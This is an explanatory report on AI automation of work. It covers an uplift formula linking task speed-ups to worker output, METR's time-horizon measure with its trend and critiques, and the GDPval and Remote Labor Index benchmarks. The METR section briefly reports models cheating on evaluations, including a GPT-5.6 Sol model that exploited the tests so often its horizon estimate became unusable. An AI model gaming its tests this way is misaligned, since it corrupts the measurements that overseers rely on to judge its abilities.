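# How close work is to being automated, and how the returns to automation are growing

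## What automating work means and how its returns are calculated

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. Farm machinery, telephone exchanges and accounting software took over tasks that people had done by hand, and since the early 2020s artificial intelligence (AI) has extended automation to knowledge work such as writing, programming, design and research. Two measures of its progress are the share of work that machines can do and the returns to automation, meaning the extra output from automating a further share of tasks.

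The evidence of late 2026 points in different directions. AI has overtaken people on a growing list of benchmarks, which are standard tests with scored answers. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects, the best model did work at least as good as the paid professional's on 41.3% of projects in November 2026, against 2.5% a year earlier, according to a Dutch news report, Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026). It still failed on most of them. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

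AI's effect on the economy has grown more slowly than its test scores. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, call this a "productivity paradox" and attribute it partly to the tests, whose designers often measure new models against older ones and prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Another reason is that when AI speeds up only some of a person's work, total output still depends heavily on the rest.

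### Tasks, jobs and automation

A task is a unit of work with an identifiable result, such as a translated contract or a floor plan, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Estimates of how much work machines could do differ considerably depending on whether they count tasks or jobs. Epoch AI used a language model to sort the tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, by whether a person could do them entirely from a computer at home. About 34% of tasks qualified, but only about 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks in that group.

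From here on, automation means that AI completes a task to a usable standard without a person doing the work, and assistance means that AI speeds up a person who still does or directs the task. For example, an autocomplete tool assists a programmer by suggesting code as they type. An autonomous agent automates the writing of code when it takes an assignment and returns a finished set of changes, but a person usually still reviews the result. That review is also a task, and it can grow as code gets easier to produce.

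Three numbers measure how AI automation affects one worker. The automated share, f, is the share of the worker's time before AI that went to tasks AI now does or speeds up. The speed-up, u, is how many times faster the worker completes one of those tasks. If a ten-hour task still needs an hour of briefing and review, u is 10. If a task is fully automated and needs no checking, it takes none of the worker's time, so u is infinite. The uplift, U, is the worker's total output, including tasks AI does not help with, as a multiple of output before AI.

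### Capability, cost, adoption and output

Automation raises four separate questions: whether AI can do a task, whether it costs less than a person, whether people and firms use it, and whether output rises. A yes to one doesn't settle the others, though people who argue about automation often confuse them.

Tests such as the Remote Labor Index and OpenAI's GDPval, which covers professional tasks, measure capability. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness, but note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. High scores would therefore not show that AI could do a whole digital profession.

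According to Scale AI, the median project in the Remote Labor Index takes a professional about 11.5 hours and pays $200. The average price is about $580 because a few projects are large. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a spending cap of $150 per project for Claude Fable 5, which led the index in July 2026 by completing 15.8% of projects acceptably. If every attempt had used the full cap, the model would have cost about $950 for each acceptable project, more than the average freelance price. At the 41.3% success rate of November's leader, the same cap would come to about $360 per acceptable project. Actual spending was lower because the Center set the caps so that few runs would reach them. But a client would also have to pay someone to find the failures and redo them.

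The review *AI and jobs* (2025) describes automation as moving existing tasks from workers to capital, which happens as AI improves or capital gets cheaper. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models a firm that gives a task to a machine once the machine's cost per unit of work falls to the worker's. If the firm switches when the two costs are equal, the switch itself adds nothing to total factor productivity, the output per combined unit of labour and capital. The gain builds up afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than the person did. Jones and Tonetti estimate that this difference in the rate of improvement was at least 3 percentage points a year in the US sectors they studied. If AI's cost suddenly fell far below the wage, there would be an immediate gain as well, but their result helps explain why newly automated tasks can have little effect on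 productivity statistics at first.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that close to 53% of the population was using generative AI within three years of its mass-market release, faster adoption than the personal computer or the internet had. The number of users is a poor guide to f, however, because someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts the same as a programmer whose agents run all day.

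Software offers the clearest view of how AI use turns into output. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, and compared each adopter of AI tools with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised the number of commits (saved bundles of code changes) by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and the number of releases by only 30%. The supply of new apps generally grew in four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The study is observational and can judge software quality only indirectly, so some of the gap between commits and releases might reflect better releases, though the lack of growth in app use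 makes that less plausible.

### The uplift formula

Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, derives a formula that connects the speed-up on some tasks to the uplift on the whole job. Kwa (2026), who like Cunningham works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, applies the same formula to AI researchers. It describes a worker with a fixed number of hours who divides them between tasks so as to produce as much value as possible:

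U = [(1 − f) + f·u^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1))

σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. When AI makes a task u times faster, the worker does u^σ times as much of it relative to other tasks. For example, if AI makes a task 10 times faster, the mix of work stays the same at σ = 0. The worker does about 1.8 times as much of the faster task relative to the others at σ = 0.25, 10 times as much at σ = 1, and 100 times as much at σ = 2.

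Tasks with σ below 1 are complements, like left and right shoes, and those with σ above 1 are substitutes, like butter and margarine. When AI speeds up one of several complementary tasks, the worker spends less time on it, because doing more of it adds little value without more of the other tasks. If the tasks are substitutes, the worker spends more time on the one that AI speeds up. Epoch AI's historical example of complements is farming, which became far more productive and shrank to 1–2% of the US economy. Its example of substitutes is textiles, which grew as a share of Britain's economy because of power looms and spinning machines.

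To derive the formula, Cunningham first writes the worker's output as a function of the amounts of two kinds of task, with a σ that stays constant whatever the amounts (a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, function). He then finds the division of hours that gives the most output and substitutes it into the function, so that output depends only on how productive an hour is on each kind of task. Finally, he multiplies productivity on the aided tasks by u and divides the new output by the old. The weights in the resulting formula, 1 − f and f, are the shares of time spent on each kind of task before AI.

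The estimated gain depends on whether the time share f is measured before or after people start using AI. Suppose the tasks are strict complements and AI makes some of them five times faster. If those tasks took 10% of the worker's time before AI, output rises by 8.7%. If they take 10% of it afterwards, output has risen by 40%, because the same work would have taken five times as long without AI. An estimate that uses current time shares from a survey as f can therefore give 8.7% when the true gain is 40%.

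Two special cases make the formula easier to use. For strict complements, as σ approaches 0, it becomes

U = 1/(1 − f + f/u)

which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law. Take someone who spends half of an eight-hour day on coding and half on other work, and whose coding becomes ten times faster. Yesterday's four hours of coding now take 24 minutes and the other work still takes four hours, so the old day's work fits into 4.4 hours and the full day yields 1.8 times as much.

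At σ = 1, which economists call the Cobb–Douglas case, the formula becomes U = u^f. The same person still codes for four hours, writes ten times as much code and does the same amount of everything else, so the uplift is the square root of 10, or about 3.2. If the tasks were perfect substitutes, the worker would drop the unaided half and get the full tenfold uplift. For any value of σ, uplift lies between the figure for strict complements and u.

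An estimate by Tamkin and McCrory (2025), which METR (2026) examines, shows how the formula works with real data. People regularly used Anthropic's chatbot Claude for about 11% of tasks, weighted by wages, and it cut the time for a task by about 80%, so f is 0.11 and u is 5. Tamkin and McCrory assumed σ = 1 and put the gain at around 17%, using f ln(u), an approximation for small changes. The exact formula, u^f, gives 19%. The same inputs give about 10% under strict complements and 44% at σ = 2. METR thinks the estimate is probably too high for a reason unrelated to σ. The fivefold speed-up applies to the requests people choose to bring to Claude, and nobody has shown that the rest of the work in O*NET's broad categories would go five times faster.

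### How large σ is

Jones and Tonetti assume σ = 0.3 between tasks. They base this on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. In their model, these values set an upper limit on σ between tasks. They also cite evidence from computers. A chip today holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3% to 3.0%. If computing were a good substitute for other inputs, its falling price should have raised that share. Demirer and colleagues estimate a similar σ of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it. They infer this from how much the gains shrink between writing code and releasing software.

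Epoch AI argues for much higher values, though for a different pair of inputs: work that people can do remotely and work that they cannot. It treats 0.5, a common figure for substitution between food and all other goods, as a pessimistic lower bound. Most published estimates for substitution between skilled and unskilled labour are between 1 and 3.

The two sets of figures conflict less than they seem to. Writing a program and checking it are both steps in making one product, and doing more writing cannot replace the checking. Across a whole economy, however, customers can buy something else and workers can change jobs. Low values are therefore the safer assumption for one worker or one production process, which is what the formula describes. The dispute over the whole economy is unresolved.

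### Why later steps are worth more

This table gives the uplift for several automated shares. The first three columns apply if AI makes the aided tasks ten times faster, and the last applies if those tasks take no time.

| Automated share f | Strict complements, u = 10 | σ = 0.3, u = 10 | σ = 1, u = 10 | Strict complements, unlimited u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 2 |
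| 0.9 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 7.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | no limit |

If tasks are strict complements and AI speeds up each automated task tenfold, automating the first tenth of the work adds 0.1 times the original daily output. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.36 times the original output, and automating the last tenth adds 4.7 times. The gains grow because once AI has taken over most tasks, nearly all of the worker's time goes to the few that remain, so automating one of those frees a large part of the day.

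At σ = 1, later steps also add more in absolute terms, but each further tenth automated multiplies output by the same 1.26. Proportional returns rise only when tasks are complements, and they shrink with each step when tasks are substitutes. The choice of σ matters most in the middle of the table, where automating half the job multiplies output by 1.8 or 3.2. Close to full automation σ hardly matters, and output is limited by u, the speed at which people can brief the AI and check its work.

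Economists and AI researchers draw different lessons from this curve. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, stresses its long flat start. Even an infinitely fast machine that does half of the work only doubles output. Computers invert matrices almost instantly, but a person must still decide which matrix is worth inverting. Scarce tasks like this one are "weak links" that hold back everything else, and growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of them.

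The same arithmetic can support great optimism. If u is unlimited, going from 90% to 99% automated multiplies output by ten, although it automates only nine more percentage points of the original work. Growth also explodes in the most extreme simulation of Jones and Tonetti's model, but only once the last weak links are gone. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to the weight that economists give to bottlenecks.

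Both views predict small gains today, so those gains can't show which view is right. The answer depends on how the human share of the work shrinks. With strict complements and unlimited AI speed, if AI took over ten percentage points of the original work every year, output would grow by 11% in the first year and by 100% in the ninth. If it instead took over a fifth of the remaining human work every year, output would grow by a steady 25% a year. If some tasks always need a person, because the law requires a human signature or customers insist on one, output would eventually stop growing. A permanent human share of 5% would cap output at twenty times its original level.

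### What the formula leaves out

The formula's most awkward omission is new tasks. Work that nobody did before AI has an f of zero, so the formula gives it no value, however useful it is. Counting it at the time it would have taken by hand overvalues it. Cunningham gives the example of spending five minutes a day with ChatGPT on literature reviews that would have taken eight hours without it, which looks like two days' work in one. But if literature reviews also took five minutes a day before AI, σ is 1 and the formula gives a gain of only about 5%.

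METR shows that the gain in value from AI lies between the uplift measured on the old mix of tasks and the uplift measured on the new mix, provided people divide their time well. Its example is an engineer who writes four documents and four pull requests (proposed code changes) a day, each taking an hour, until AI halves the time for a pull request. The old day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. If the engineer switches to four documents and eight pull requests, the new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 50%. With equal weight on both kinds of output and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, the gain in value is 41%. The two measures differ much more when the speed-up is large. A fivefold speed-up on work that took half the day gives an uplift of 67% on the old tasks and 200% on the new ones, and a gain in value of 124%. METR uses the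 term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quicker. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the mathematics.

The formula also treats every unit of output as equal in quality. Kwa lists ways this assumption can fail for programmers: AI may write more lines of code for the same function, and people may build tools they would otherwise not have thought worth the effort. Both raise measured output faster than its value. The order of tasks also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models production as a sequence of steps in which AI can take over neighbouring steps as one block. Automating a single step may then bring little return until AI can also handle the steps on either side, so returns grow in jumps rather than along the smooth curve the formula gives.

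Other inputs can be scarce too. An AI laboratory needs chips for its experiments, so tripling its researchers' productivity does not triple the pace of discovery if its computing power stays the same. Kwa therefore distinguishes researchers' uplift from the speed-up of research as a whole.

Finally, the formula assumes that workers know exactly how much AI helps with each task and can change their working day without effort or expense. Real workers act on their own estimates of how much AI helps, which can be wrong, and they spend hours learning tools that may become useful only later. Firms have to rewrite procedures, retrain staff and decide who answers for mistakes before they see any gains.

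## METR's time horizons: how long a task AI can complete

Applying the uplift formula requires knowing which tasks AI can do. The best-known measure of this is METR's time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because ordinary benchmark scores are hard to translate into practical ability.

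The horizon describes how difficult a task is and has little to do with how long the AI works. When AI agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people, partly because they often write working code in one go. The task must also be a single piece of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to complete each task as quickly as they can with the same instructions and tools the AI will get. Most tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task is to write code that matches payments and avoids duplicates when records arrive from different time zones and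 in different currencies. Human experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes to complete it, according to Marcus and Davis's critique of the measure, *The latest AI scaling graph*.

METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times humans took to complete it successfully. One very slow attempt distorts this mean less than it would an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the time taken by the person who tested the task.

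METR then gives the tasks to an AI agent, which makes six independent attempts at each one. Programs score the results, and human reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve used for probabilities, to the agent's successes and failures. One way to write it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which p reaches 0.8.

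Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86. Its odds of success are even on a two-hour task and fall by a factor of four each time the task gets five times longer, so they are four to one (80%) on a 24-minute task and one to four (20%) on a ten-hour task. Its 99% horizon would be about 35 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

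Real agents' success rates vary less smoothly with task length than the fitted curve implies. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A person saves less time than the length of the horizon, because they have to brief the AI, check its work and redo the tasks it fails. Suppose briefing and checking take 30 minutes for a two-hour task, and the person does the task by hand whenever the AI fails. At 50% success, the person spends 90 minutes on average, a speed-up (u) of 1.3. At 80% success, they spend 54 minutes, a speed-up of 2.2.

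### The trend

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025.

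In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks, moved to new testing software and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table compares the old and new estimates, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Original version | January 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks that take people 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Doubling time, 2019 onwards | 195.8 days | 196.5 days |
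| Doubling time, models since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days |
| Doubling time, models since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |
| GPT-5's horizon, minutes | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, minutes | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The long-run doubling time stayed at about seven months, though that figure combines the new results with old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest. The recent trend became steeper because the new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so part of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks.

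The choice of starting year matters even more. The horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196.5 days, and 17-fold if it doubles every 88.6 days. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates roughly tenfold annual growth, compared with about threefold before 2024. It also predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once spending on reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success) takes up a sizeable share of the computing budget and can no longer grow faster than the budget itself.

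Growth in time horizons did not slow in the first months of 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR employee, notes that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and by May METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

### Why measurements above 16 hours are unreliable

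METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. To estimate a time horizon, METR needs some tasks the agent can do and some it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Lee reports that David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy".

According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. Six attempts at each give 30 runs, but an agent often succeeds or fails every time on the same task, so these runs provide much less evidence than 30 independent ones would. Solving one more task can therefore move the time horizon estimate by hours. The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR had measured them for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

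Cheating by models adds further uncertainty to these estimates. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited the tests so often that its estimated horizon in June 2026 was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million.

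METR has therefore begun to measure other things, and in July 2026 it introduced the "expenditure horizon", the budget up to which spending on an AI yields more improvement per dollar than spending on a person. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, which used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The best two improved the record by about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. Unlike a pass-or-fail task, this test also counts the cost of computing for experiments.

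In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities on five tasks, including a low-budget version of the same speed contest and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments.

On November 20, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, growth remained exponential for some capabilities, but the models were weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

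Even so, models' judgement improved. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, where models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". METR's staff would not have used any of the designs, though, so the higher rating seems to mean that the work was competent but still added little. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

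### Test tasks and real work

The people METR times are new to the task, like a freelancer or a recent hire. Someone who already knows the project would often finish much sooner, so an eight-hour horizon covers less than eight hours of an experienced employee's work. Experienced developers' familiarity with their projects may help explain why AI tools slowed them down in METR's early-2025 trial.

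The tasks are also tidier than ordinary work. They have clear goals, a program can score them, and they involve no colleagues or customers. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they are so contrived that we can learn almost nothing from the results about how jobs will be automated. METR had already listed most of these differences itself, and it found that agents do worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judge the whole result.

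METR tested the effect of automated grading on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that counts an AI's solution to a real problem from an open-source software project as correct if it passes the project's tests. Four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes from three projects. They also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had already accepted and approved only 68%, so METR adjusted for their strictness. Even after this adjustment, they would have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) lists poor code quality and breaches of the projects' conventions among the reasons.

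The study probably understates what agents can contribute in practice, because they had no chance to respond to the reviewers, as a human programmer would. The models it tested also date from 2024 and 2025. FrontierCode 2.0, a newer benchmark that the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades code changes by whether a maintainer would merge them into the project. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in November.

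OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, provides a more direct check, using the company's own records to estimate how often its agents complete research tasks without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

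In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses these data to criticize forecasts based on METR's chart. Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and broken tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from general benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

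The gap between horizons on METR's clean tasks and on real work depends on the success rate. Naam's 16 minutes and OpenAI's two October figures all lie close to one logistic curve, with a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours on METR's clean tasks in the spring, so the gap at 50% is at least sevenfold. Naam says METR had expected the experts' knowledge of their field to account for a gap of up to tenfold. At 80% the gap is several times larger, because real work contains many short tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as an unclear request. Reliable automation is therefore further away than the 50% chart suggests, even for a company whose staff are unusually good at using AI.

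### Time horizons in other fields

METR's chart covers little outside software, machine learning and security. In July 2025 METR estimated horizons in other fields from existing benchmarks. Contest mathematics, science questions and coding contests had horizons of roughly one to three hours or more. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, though they grew at a similar rate. Tesla's driving software improved far more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year.

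Those levels are now out of date, but when fields improve at the same rate, the differences between them can be converted into time lags. If two fields' horizons both double every 131 days and one is 40 times shorter, that field trails the other by a little under two years. At 100 times shorter, it trails by almost two and a half. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude, so no single figure can describe how close work as a whole is to automation.

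### Whether human hours measure difficulty

Marcus and Davis praise the care that went into METR's tasks but reject ranking them by how long they take people. A task can take a person hours because it is long and dull, or minutes because the person uses skills that machines lack.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models to test how a task's difficulty for AI relates to the time it takes humans. METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian allowed any smooth relationship and found that it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

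This partly supports Marcus and Davis. Between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 at the end of 2024, the best models crossed a range of task lengths in which human time predicts difficulty poorly, so progress in those years looked faster than it was. The later rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours was above that range, where human time predicts difficulty much better.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to any talk of exponential improvement in AI because no measure of AI ability has a scale on which each step means the same amount of "better", as each degree Celsius means the same amount of "hotter". Without such a scale, one can't call a gain large or small. METR's trend does not need one if it describes only the length of tasks. Hours are also the natural unit for the automated share (f), which is a share of working time. But f can't be calculated from the time horizon alone, because it also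 depends on how much of a job consists of tasks of each length.

Another dispute is over which success rate to use. When the Mythos Preview result caused alarm in May 2026, Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% was a low bar and that METR's tasks still had plenty of room to test models at 80% or 95%. Naam puts the model's 80% horizon at about four hours, well within the range METR's tasks cover. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so it expects the same at higher levels. The similar growth rates support the trend, but they don't make a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success dependable on 16-hour tasks.

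Witkin also complains that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. Most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. If their times are wrong by the same factor for every task, the trend line moves up or down but its slope stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with several corrections to the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

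The horizons themselves moved much more. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every 131 days, that shifts the date AI reaches any given horizon by about five months. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28–47%, because people who gave up would have needed longer than those who finished.

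If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, their faster times would make long tasks look shorter than they are. The estimated horizons for the newest models would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the data.

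## GDPval and the Remote Labor Index: AI output judged against paid professionals

METR ranks tasks by how long they take people and mostly uses computer programs to grade the AI's work. Two other tests have people compare the AI's finished work with a professional's. OpenAI's GDPval covers office tasks that mostly take a few hours. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, covers whole freelance projects, many of them in design, video and 3D modelling. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched or beat the professional on 84.9% of GDPval tasks but on only 6.3% of Remote Labor Index projects, so neither figure measures the share of all work that AI can do. The scores differ mostly because the tests cover different kinds of work and their judges have different standards for a pass.

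### How OpenAI built GDPval

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose the 44 occupations in *GDPval* from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product, including finance, health care, government and manufacturing. In each sector they picked the mainly digital occupations that earn the most in total wages, taking four from retail and five from each of the others. A language model classified each occupation's O*NET tasks as digital or non-digital, and an occupation counted as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by importance, frequency and relevance. Together the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year.

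The occupations in GDPval include lawyers, software developers, pharmacists, film editors, concierges and police supervisors. Registered nurses are also included, although GDPval covers only the work they do at a computer.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote GDPval's tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the finished product the professional made for it. In one, the sound technician of a touring band needs a one-page stage plan showing where every microphone, monitor and amplifier goes. In another, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii must write a reservations procedure from a list of steps and some screenshots. Other professionals reviewed each task about five times to check that it was realistic and that a colleague could complete it from the files supplied. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation,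 and the paper's scores come from a public subset of 220.

Patwardhan and colleagues say that a task takes an expert seven hours on average, but the mean in their summary statistics is 8.6 hours for the full set. The median is four hours, so a typical task is about half a day's work. The mean is higher because a few tasks are very long, the longest taking 605 hours.

To grade the AI, a professional from the same occupation reads the request and the files, then ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by the human expert. This took over an hour per comparison. Each model attempted each task three times and three graders judged each attempt, so a model's score is based on almost 2,000 verdicts. That many are needed because two experts judging the same work agreed only 71% of the time, counting half when one of them called a tie. Graders could also guess where the work came from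 more easily than OpenAI wanted, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

### From half to 85%

In September 2025 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals' work. GPT-5 scored about 39%, and GPT-4o, released in spring 2024, scored 12.5%. Claude did best on layout and appearance, and GPT-5 did best on following instructions and calculating correctly. Models came closest to matching the professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade.

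The top score had risen to roughly 74% in Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' *GDPval* poster (2026) for ICLR, a machine learning conference. Brand and Burnham's February 2026 review of the test for Epoch AI attributes that score to GPT-5.2 Pro and splits it into 60% wins and 14% ties. The latest figures on the original test, from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, are 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

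A model matches the professionals at a score of 57%, not 100%. A second professional exactly as good as the first would win as often as they lost, so they would score 50% plus half the share of ties, and 14% of comparisons were ties. GPT-5.2 Pro scored well above 57%, so by early 2026 the best AI work had overtaken the experts' on these tasks, as these graders judged them.

Work that lost a comparison was often still usable. Patwardhan and colleagues gave a sample of GPT-5's losing entries to other experts. Close to half of the ratings were "acceptable but subpar", meaning that someone could have used the work, and 23% put the AI's version ahead after all. About 29% were "bad" or "catastrophic". Catastrophic failures, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer, made up roughly 3% of the losses, or about one task in fifty overall. For a firm that handles thousands of cases, these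 failures could matter more than the average score.

OpenAI has since moved to a harder test, GDPval v2. The company's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, describes it as an internal benchmark of long, complex workflows taken from real projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra and used 22% fewer output tokens (the units of text a model produces). The gain doesn't show how far the model still is from matching a professional, and outsiders can't rerun the test because it is internal.

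### Why an Elo rating is not a win rate

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs the public part of the original GDPval on dozens of models and reports the results as chess-style Elo ratings. In its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 led in late November 2026 with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margin of error is about 26 points, so the gaps are too small to rank the three.

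An Elo rating predicts the result of a contest between two entrants from the difference in their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

GDPval-AA rates models on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one of winning a contest, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1600. Opus 5.5 is 266 points above it, so it should win about 82% of their contests. Unlike a GDPval score, that percentage doesn't compare the model with people, because GDPval-AA includes no human work. Even if every model in the table gained 200 points on the reference model, the ratings would not show whether any of them could beat the professionals.

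Ratings can show how AI compares with people only if people are rated too. The Remote Labor Index includes them, with the human set at 1,000, but converting its ratings into match rates is still rough. Its best agent in October 2025 had a rating of 509. The formula implies that it would match the professional 5.6% of the time, but the direct count was 2.5%.

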